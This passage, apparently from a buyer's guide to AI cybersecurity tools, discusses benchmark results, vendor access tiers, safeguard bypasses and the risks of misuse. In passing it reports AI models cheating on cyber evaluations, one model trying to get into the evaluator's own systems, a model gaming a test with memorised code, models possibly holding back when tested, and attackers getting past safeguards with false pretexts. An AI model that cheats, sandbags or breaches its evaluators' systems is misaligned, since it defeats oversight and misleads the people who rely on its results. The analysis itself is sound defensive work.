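For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 in 10, it is about 31 to 83 per cent. The two ranges overlap across most of their length. If nine successes fell at random among twenty runs, ten for each checkpoint, a gap of three or more would occur about 37 per cent of the time. So the scores on The Last Ones are only weak evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger than the earlier one or GPT-5.5. The later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and that is better evidence that it was stronger.

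The difference on Zero Energy is clear even with few runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs give an interval of about 76 to 100 per cent for the success rate, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Small samples matter most when a vendor claims that its tool cannot do something. If a tool fails ten times out of ten, the interval for its success rate still reaches 28 per cent. It would have to fail about 73 times in a row to bring the upper end down to 5 per cent.

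An attacker also needs to succeed only once, so a success rate that would make a tool annoying for a defender can be enough for a criminal. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent, which gives the attacker about a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once. At 11 per cent per attempt, the low end of the interval, at least one of ten attempts still succeeds about two-thirds of the time.

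The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose a model can always break into three of ten companies but never into the other seven. Its average success rate is 30 per cent, but an attacker who tries one of those seven a hundred times will fail every time. Repeated runs on one range are closer to independent than attempts on the hundreds of different flaws averaged in a benchmark score. On a real network, a failed attempt may also alert someone who then closes the way in.

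Buyers should also check how the tester counted successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 long attack scenarios, with an average success rate of 59 per cent. The first figure is more useful for judging what a patient attacker could do, and the average for judging how dependable the tool will be in daily work.

### Exploit writing on known flaws

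*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem of small samples by testing models on 898 flaws. These come from ordinary programs, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have. A second AI checks that the exploit used the assigned flaw, because models sometimes get in another way.

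Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17 per cent (interval roughly 15 to 20), and GPT-5.5 on 120, or 13 per cent (roughly 11 to 16). These intervals are narrow, but the two models were tested under different conditions. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and only one AI judge, Claude, assessed its results, while most others had two. In a check against human experts, Claude twice accepted an exploit that used the wrong flaw. Testing on more tasks would reduce random error but would not correct for these differences.

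The scoring rule also excludes some break-ins that are relevant to a threshold. GPT-5.5 broke into the software on 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a flaw other than the one it had been given. Wang and colleagues did not count these 90 as successes because they wanted to compare the models on the same flaws. They are still relevant to whether a model can break into software without being given a flaw, although the model may have remembered some of these flaws from older versions of the programs.

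OpenAI's own ExploitGym scores are difficult to compare with these. Its figure for GPT-5.5, 25.95 per cent, is nearly twice the 13 per cent that Wang and colleagues measured. A different harness, time limit or rule for counting success could produce such a gap. OpenAI's scores are also difficult to compare with each other. It reported 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber but later reported 32.1 per cent for the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber. Readers cannot tell from scores in separate announcements whether OpenAI changed the test or its settings, or whether the newer model was worse at this task.

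The later announcement at least compares models, and GPT-6 Cyber scored about six points higher than Astra. OpenAI developed GPT-6 Cyber by training Astra for security work. Some of the gap could come from refusals, because a model that refuses fewer requests will score higher even if it is no more skilful. But refusals do not seem to explain all of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Cyber did better on most security tasks even when the comparison included only tasks that Astra had attempted.

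### Attacks on current systems

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests models on real phones, databases, browsers and other systems. Irregular gives the model an objective, such as reading a protected file, but doesn't plant a flaw or suggest where to look. Many of the systems run current software, so the model may have to find a zero-day.

Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database that let an attacker run commands on the server. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, Elite, and Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

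This appears to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which Astra combined unknown flaws in a hardened browser and took control of the computer. Irregular's browser case shows how the two accounts could both be true. Astra wrote a working exploit for the browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox that normally confines such code, and a complete attack would have needed another flaw to escape it. "Hardened" can mean anything from well-written software to software with all its usual protections running. OpenAI had access to more of its own evidence, and Irregular had less stake in how the model was classified, so a buyer should ask both which protections were on.

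The difficulty labels are also approximate. Astra solved 30 per cent of the Medium challenges and 39 per cent of the Hard ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Because nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language and how closely experts have already examined the code. It advises reading results across the whole set.

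FrontierCyber changes as software makers issue patches and flaws become public, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark, tested at the same time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges in an earlier version. Astra's success rate was about two and a half times Sol's when both were tested on the same version, but it would appear to be four times Sol's if compared with that older score.

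### From the model's score to the product's ability

All these scores describe a model in a particular setting, which differs from the product a vendor sells. Wang and colleagues tested how much the safeguards matter by repeating the GPT-5.5 experiment with OpenAI's usual safety filters switched on. The model, which had exploited 120 flaws without the filters, exploited none with them. In 88 per cent of cases the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. The researchers used their ordinary prompts and did not try to evade the filters, so a determined user with a jailbreak might get further.

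The target's defences also made a large difference. The main ExploitGym results come from software with some standard protections turned off. Wang and colleagues then turned them on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The higher totals may be more relevant where such protections are missing, whether on the buyer's own systems or on those of outsiders whom a misused tool would attack.

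Extra time helps some models more than others. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still solving tasks well after two hours and had not clearly levelled off. A vendor that lets its tool run for a week could therefore get much more from one model than from another, and the two-hour scores would not show how much more.

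The vendor's harness can also raise the result. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* links improved results on difficult attack tasks partly to better harnesses. Using several models in one product can have the same effect. On ExploitGym, different models solved different tasks, and all the runs combined, including the longer ones, solved 239 tasks. A vendor that sent every flaw to several models could therefore outscore the best single model without any developer releasing anything new.

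Even models from one family can behave very differently. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with access for approved defenders, completed 2 per cent of the same requests.

Developers sometimes answer alarming results by saying that the tested model differed from the one the public uses. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some outside tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards and so do not represent its ordinary behaviour. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter safeguards. That reply is fair for ordinary accounts, but it is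 less reassuring for a product whose customers have permission to do advanced work, because they meet fewer safeguards, as would anyone who stole their credentials.

### How test results mislead

Once a model scores close to 100 per cent on a test, the result can show that the model has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond that level it is. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but AISI could not say by how much. It had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Harder tests may not last long either. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the test, Zero Energy, took five months to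 build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

A model may also have seen the test material in training. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original program can notice what the testers changed. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the knowledge is already in the model. The model would have no memory of a buyer's private code, so its score might overstate how well it would do there.

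GLM-5.3 can still do harm. In separate tests, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It also refused nothing in those tests, so a vendor that uses it cannot rely on the model's own refusals.

AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol was the model most inclined to search the internet for solutions, and how another model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems during a task that a set-up mistake had made impossible. A model that cheats gets credit for a skill it has not shown, though the cheating may reveal a different one, so testers have to read the record of what the model did as well as its answer.

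Models can also score below their ability. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds even with the filters off. A model that recognises it is being tested might also behave more cautiously than it would in use, or hold back on purpose. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that such awareness limits what its alignment tests reveal. So a high score obtained without cheating is good evidence of ability, but a low score is only weak evidence that the ability is missing.

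Finally, many of the figures come from companies that sell the models or tools being tested. A developer chooses which tests to publish and how much effort to put into getting good results from the model, and a vendor can do the same with its product. Outside testers reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they aren't fully independent. Irregular and AISI depend on developers for early access and for versions without safeguards, and Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview part of ExploitGym.

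### What to request from the vendor

The most useful evidence is a test by someone other than the vendor or the model's developer, using the same model version, harness, permissions and limits on time and spending that the buyer will have. AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 show why the version matters. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI broke them, but AISI could not check whether the final configuration held because the version it received had a fault.

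Testers should run the product with its safeguards on and, where the developer permits it, with them off. The first test shows what an employee could obtain by asking, provided the testers also try to get around the safeguards. The second shows what someone could do after getting past them. If the vendor cannot switch the safeguards off, the developer's results for the bare model are the best substitute, though the vendor's harness may be better than the developer's.

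For each result, the report should give the number of attempts and successes, the budget for each attempt, the starting position, which defences were running, and whether anyone steered the model. It should also state whether the test material was public before the model's training ended. The assessor can then match the evidence to the threshold.

| If the threshold is about... | Look for... | Then check... |
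|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | Tests on current software with no planted flaw | How many systems, and whether all their usual protections were on |
| Writing exploits | A benchmark such as ExploitGym | Whether the target's defences were on, and what counted as success |
| Carrying out a whole attack alone | Several runs on a cyber range | Where the model started, and whether anyone was defending |
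| Helping people of a given skill | A controlled uplift trial | Whether the participants resemble the people the threshold describes |

If a vendor has no evidence for a row, the buyer should record that part of the threshold as untested rather than fill the gap with a score from another row. For instance, a capture-the-flag result does not prove that a tool could not attack a whole network, because it tests a different ability.

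A buyer can fill some gaps by piloting the tool on an isolated copy of its own systems. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) warns that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use, and a copy of the buyer's network is closer to real use than any public benchmark. It also contains private code that the model is unlikely to have memorised. But a pilot of ten runs has the same wide margins of error as AISI's tests, and it covers only one network. It is therefore better at showing that a tool can do more than the vendor claimed than at ruling that out.

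Test results also go out of date. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview improved on the earlier one under the same model name, so it is not enough for the vendor to tell the buyer when it switches models. The buyer also needs new test results when the vendor changes the checkpoint, the harness or the safeguards.

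## Who may use the tool

The harm a tool could do depends on how capable it is and who uses it. Access control here means deciding who may use which capabilities. For example, a developer can let anyone use a model to review code, let verified companies use it to confirm that a flaw is real, and let only a few testing teams use it to break into networks.

Developers combine several checks to control who may use the tool. An identity check establishes who a person or company is but not whether they do security work, so developers also ask for proof of legitimate work, such as a professional certificate or a past test report. Account security keeps outsiders from using an approved account. Seat limits cap the number of people who share one approval, and revocation ends access for someone who should no longer have it. A strong check of one kind doesn't make up for the lack of another. For example,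 a dishonest employee of a real security firm could pass the identity check, hold the right certificates and sign in with a secure key. The developer would then have to notice the misuse and revoke access.

Security vendors used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. As Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out, they now also compete on access to models. AI developers help decide who gets that access. Vendors therefore have a reason to advertise their access, and a buyer needs to know what a developer's approval covers.

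### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the cyber safeguards on the company's generally available models as conservative. They block most cyber work, but verified users, who are grouped into three tiers, face fewer blocks. In the table below, a penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker in such tests.

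| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration tests, exploit development, building offensive tools | Tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
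| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the same models, among them the Mythos series, but differ in how much the safeguards block. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including any request with a stated malicious intent and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it fails.

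An applicant for Defense Access verifies its identity, describes its security work and accepts the terms. Red Team Access requires much more. An in-house team must name its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also document the company's security programme, for instance with a SOC 2 report or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year, and provide evidence of skill, such as certified testers or a redacted test report.

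A testing firm may need only one document, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A credit is good evidence that the firm can find flaws but weak evidence that it supervises its staff. Anthropic partly covers supervision by requiring every Red Team applicant to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. These are the applicant's own statements, but a buyer can ask the firm for the records behind them.

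Every administrator of an organisation counts towards the seat limit, and if the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls back within it. A vendor with 75 approved testers could cut off its whole team by appointing one more administrator. Anthropic's Team plans cannot separate users, so everyone in the organisation gets Defense Access, including people who do no security work.

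Anthropic is also tightening its rules on credentials. Software usually calls a model with an API key, which works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use it until it expires or someone cancels it. Defense Access users must currently replace their keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived keys in this tier and will require login methods that resist phishing, such as a hardware security key that does not work on a fake login page. The company recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program presents proof of identity from the system it runs on and receives a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent key to steal.

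A product whose scheduled scans still depend on stored keys could stop working on that date, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor has made the change. Anthropic's instructions for vendors in the higher tiers are inconsistent. Applicants must attest that they replace keys every seven days, but the set-up guide for Anthropic's developer console requires them to turn keys off.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that existing members of Glasswing, the company's earlier scheme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos models, would also move into this tier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 partners and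 adds about 150 more, chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. A vendor may therefore hold Specialized Access because many people rely on its software, rather than because it is authorised to test critical systems such as power grids.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue, for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and individuals cannot apply for it. Unlike Anthropic's tiers, OpenAI's also affect which models a user can access, and a tier can reduce refusals on one model but not another.

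| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

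A buyer learns little from a vendor's claim of Blue access unless the vendor also names the model. With GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in every run on AISI's hardest range, Blue users face the same safeguards as users with no approval.

Persona, an identity-verification company, first confirms that an organisation is a genuine business, and OpenAI then judges whether it is suitable. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires Red organisations to use single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's own system and lose access when the employer closes their account. By default, software that calls GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from an internet address on an approved list, so a stolen key would not work from any other address.

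Approval does not reduce refusals until Daybreak is switched on. An account owner has to enable it for particular roles or projects, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user then has to switch it on before making a request. These steps make accidental use less likely and let a buyer limit access to, for example, four people in a department of forty.

Individuals can get Blue if they pass an identity check, pay for an eligible plan and register a physical security key. If they later remove the key, OpenAI can withdraw its approval, and registering another key does not automatically restore that approval.

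### How much the tiers change

Anthropic measured the effect of its safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 using CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The company ran each of the benchmark's ten challenges five times at three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports the results.

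| Level of access | Trials | Blocked at some point | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 50 | 0 | 34 |

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the same model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards. The Red Team result is 68 per cent, so the safeguards for that tier gave no measurable protection on this test. To stop a Red Team user from carrying out attacks like these, Anthropic would have to rely on vetting applicants well, or on noticing the misuse and withdrawing access. The safeguards still block some Red Team requests, including deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, but nothing in the ten challenges triggered them.

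The exact success rates are uncertain. If all 50 trials were independent, the Wilson interval would be about 54 to 79 per cent for Red Team and about 3 to 19 per cent for Defense, but five attempts at the same challenge are not independent. If all four Defense successes came from one challenge, they would suggest that the safeguards miss one kind of attack, and an attacker who found it might succeed most of the time. If they came from four different challenges, the safeguards would be failing occasionally across many kinds of attack. Either way, the gap between 4 successes and 34 is too large to put down to chance.

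ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) treats the 67.6 per cent as the result for Specialized Access. This is approximate, because that tier has the fewest blocks but still has some. The figures may also understate what approved users can do, because those users can choose Mythos 5.2, which scored 76.3 per cent on the same benchmark, instead of Opus 5.5.

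A buyer that gives an employee a Red Team seat should assume that the model will do nearly all the offensive work the employee requests, and that it will do the same for anyone who steals the employee's account. The buyer's choice of who gets a seat is therefore one of the main safeguards. Anthropic suggests Red Team seats only for penetration testers and offensive researchers, Defense Access for the rest of the security team, and no special access for everyone else.

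### Approval does not extend to customers

For a buyer, the most important rule in either scheme is that a vendor may not pass its own approval on to customers.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harm. Customers who receive only a suggested patch cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic will therefore consider managed services and constrained products, but not yet products that let customers prompt the model.

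The argument is stronger for products that only patch the customer's own code, since those patches are of little use to an attacker. A list of unpatched flaws in another company's program could be very useful to an attacker, even if the customer never typed a prompt. So a buyer should ask how a constrained product checks that customers have a right to scan the code they submit.

A vendor applying for this further approval describes how the offering works and what customers receive, names a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and accepts additional partner terms. For a constrained product, Anthropic accepts applications only at the Defense level and only if data retention is on.

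Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accepts constrained products only for Defense Access, which limits what a vendor can sell. Suppose a company advertises the program's reduced safeguards and sells a product that runs a penetration test whenever a customer presses a button. Penetration testing belongs to the Red Team tier, and under Defense Access, Anthropic's safeguards interrupted 46 of the 50 attacks in the CyScenarioBench test. The vendor might have its own staff run each test as a managed service, with the button only placing an order. It might instead use the generally available models, with their ordinary blocks, or another developer's model. If none of these is true, the vendor may be breaking Anthropic's terms.

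OpenAI bars Daybreak users from extending access to their customers and refers vendors with customer-facing products to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. Buying OpenAI's services does not guarantee approval for Daybreak.

OpenAI also excludes "externally offered security services" from what it calls internal use. Another rule lets approved users test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. A retailer could therefore test its payment provider's systems with the provider's consent, since its own team would be doing the work for the retailer itself. But a firm that sells such tests to retailers appears to need a partner agreement, even when every client has given permission.

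A buyer can also apply for approval in its own name. Anthropic lets customers of some third-party platforms link their accounts and apply for Defense or Red Team Access through the platform. The buyer then holds the approval and must comply with the seat limits and security requirements. A buyer that only hires outside testers does not need to apply, because Anthropic expects the testing firm to do so.

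### When a vendor advertises membership

Before Anthropic introduced the three tiers, several vendors announced that they had joined its programme. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* describes verified access for the vendor's security research team. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reported that ArmorCode's research and engineering teams would use the access. Escape, whose whole platform is offensive security software, quotes its technology chief as saying that the access is for research. All three vendors describe internal use, and none claims that the approval covers the product it sells.

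According to Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company's researchers use Anthropic's AI to study attacks and turn the results into content for customers, who do not interact with the model. Anthropic counts work on a company's own products as internal use, but counts work on "a product they use", where "they" means the customers, as external use. Research that improves a commercial product could fit either description. Cymulate may well have settled this with Anthropic, and a buyer should ask to see the answer in writing.

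The following questions should settle most cases.

| Ask the vendor... | Because... |
|---|---|
| Which organisation and account hold the approval? | Anthropic's approval does not carry over to a company's other accounts, and OpenAI ties its approval to a named organisation |
| Which tier does it have, and which model does the product use? | Older memberships may cover only older models, and OpenAI's Blue tier leaves some models unchanged |
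| Which approval covers this product or service? | Ordinary membership covers only the vendor's own work |
| Who writes the prompts, and what does the customer receive? | This determines whether Anthropic treats the offering as managed, constrained or not yet eligible |
| Which employees and contractors can reach the model directly? | They have more freedom than any customer, and anyone who steals their credentials gets it too |

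The vendor should be able to document its membership. Applicants can download their application and the terms from Anthropic's portal, and Anthropic emails its decision. A buyer needs to see the decision too, because the application shows only what the vendor asked for. OpenAI's onboarding confirmation should name the approved models, users and organisation. A vendor may have good reason to redact parts of these documents, but if it will not show any of them, the buyer should record the membership as unverified and assess the product as though it had no special approval.

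If a vendor passes this check by showing an approval for a managed service, its staff run the tests. The buyer then depends on those staff, who can prompt the model and see everything it finds. The questions a buyer would normally ask about its own team, such as how it handles background checks, logins and departing employees, now apply to the vendor's staff.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

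In April 2026 a small group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, when Anthropic had given it to only about 50 partners. Bloomberg reported the story first. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, one person used their job at an Anthropic contractor to reach the model, then shared it with others. The group used the naming patterns of earlier models to work out where Anthropic hosted this one. It had learned those patterns from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers.

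Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* adds that the group met in a private online channel about unreleased models and had reportedly used Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it was investigating reports of possible unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, and that it had found no indication that the incident affected its internal systems. This statement confirms the investigation, but the details of the method still come from Bloomberg's sources.

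If the account is right, the group got in through a contractor's credentials and a predictable address. Those are matters of account security, so stricter vetting of Anthropic's partners would have made no difference.

Blocking harmful requests would not have helped either, because the group reportedly avoided security work and asked for simple things such as websites. Tom's Hardware suggests the group wanted to escape notice, while Bloomberg's source said the members were interested in experimenting and meant no harm. Whatever the motive, stopping them would have required someone to notice that unauthorized people were logging in.

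A buyer can ask a vendor about its contractors. The vendor should know which outside companies can reach the model, whether their logins stop working when a contract ends, and whether anyone reviews unusual logins as well as unusual prompts. It should also be able to explain what would stop someone who has a contractor's login and has found the model's address. If its only protection is that the address is secret, the vendor has the weakness that this group reportedly used.

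### How a buyer can lose a tool overnight

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to disable both models for every customer. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

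The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that this did not justify recalling the model, and reported that weaker models could do the same. Customers had not caused the suspension and could not have prevented it. Everyone lost access to Mythos 5, including the partners Anthropic had vetted for it.

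The US government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco had kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. A buyer outside the United States should not assume it would regain access as soon as an American competitor.

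Anthropic restored Fable 5 with an added classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A buyer should therefore retest a tool that returns from suspension before relying on it again.

Switching to another US developer might not have avoided the problem. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. Such controls would not have helped a customer in June, because Anthropic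 switched the models off for everyone, but they might help if a developer could apply a future order selectively.

Buyers can also lose access because of a vendor's error or a model's retirement. OpenAI removed some individual Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process, then asked the users to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. It plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so any product that calls the model directly will need to switch to another model by then.

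Much the same preparations work for all these cases. A buyer can keep copies of its findings outside the vendor's system so it can keep patching if the tool becomes unavailable. It can also require the vendor to name a replacement model and test the product with it beforehand. The replacement may need its own approval, and Anthropic's Red Team reviews alone take two weeks or more, so a vendor that applies only after a suspension would leave its buyers without the tool for a long time. A buyer that depends on the tool to meet a legal deadline or release a product also needs people who can do some of the work without it.

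### Tools that run on open-weight models

An open-weight model is one possible replacement, because a downloaded copy keeps working when a developer suspends its service. It may also be capable enough for some of the work. When Anthropic checked the Amazon findings, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produced the same exploit demonstration. These flaws were fairly simple, so the result is not evidence that Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on harder ones.

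A buyer who chooses a tool built on an open-weight model gives up the developer's access checks, because nobody approves the people who download the model and no developer can revoke their access. The vendor has no outside approval to show, so the buyer has to examine how the vendor verifies customers, what proof of legitimate work it accepts, how its staff log in, and how quickly it can close an account. A vendor that sells to anyone with a credit card in effect has no access control, regardless of what its terms of use prohibit.

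Control over who uses the product depends largely on where it runs. A vendor that hosts it can verify customers, limit seats and cut off a user within minutes. If it runs on the buyer's own computers, the buyer is responsible for most of this. An employee who copies the files before leaving can keep using them even after the buyer closes the employee's account.

How much a stolen copy matters depends on what the vendor added to the original model. The thief could already get that model, but a harness that makes it much better at attacks, or a version retrained to write exploits, could be a real gain. The buyer should ask the vendor to compare the product's test results with the unmodified model's, as it would when judging how close the tool is to a capability threshold. If the difference is large, the buyer should keep the files on a few controlled machines and let staff use the running service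 without being able to copy the files.

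## Whether restricting access reduces harm

Vetting and refusals cost legitimate users time and sometimes stop them from doing work they have permission to do. Developers accept this cost because they expect the restrictions to prevent more harm than they cause. Their argument has four premises:

1. The tool gives attackers an ability they lack.
2. Attackers cannot readily get that ability elsewhere.
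3. Vetting excludes more attackers than defenders.
4. Defenders use the time gained to fix software.

Even perfect vetting hinders only defenders if attackers can download an equally good model. Restricting access also only delays attacks if nobody fixes the vulnerabilities in the meantime.

### What attackers gain

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a security firm and were running authorised tests. The model sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

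State-backed hackers could already break into companies, so the campaign is better evidence that AI saves skilled attackers labour than that it gives anyone a new ability. An attacker who needs fewer people can still go after more targets. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate.

The evidence from 2026 is more varied. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In November, OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts to use its models to cause harm, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, though attempts can fail. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test, which is clearer evidence that models can break into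 a real company, but no criminal was involved.

Less is known about people with little training. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, a start-up's technology chief with a hobbyist's interest in security, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The search took two hours. But Justicz had already found a flaw in the same code and told the model to look for others at least as serious, so he knew more than the novices whom most capability thresholds describe.

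None of these cases includes a comparison with what the same people could have done without AI. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a flyingpenguin piece critical of Anthropic, makes this complaint about Mythos Preview's system card. The card's seven pages on cyber danger contain no comparison baseline and never mention fuzzers, programs that researchers have long used to find flaws by feeding software unusual input. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models. Skill also still helps, since security vendors that tried Mythos and its rivals got the best results when experienced researchers checked the findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

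These objections have weakened since the spring. In April AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to CyberScoop. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every run on Zero Energy after a single instruction. A user needs less skill when the model can do that much alone, so the premise is now plausible for the strongest models, though nobody has measured the uplift.

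### What attackers can get elsewhere

The main alternative to a restricted model is an open-weight one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese models with older closed ones. The models had five tries at each of 70 short tasks and also attempted AISI's cyber ranges.

| Open-weight model | Equivalent on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
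|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
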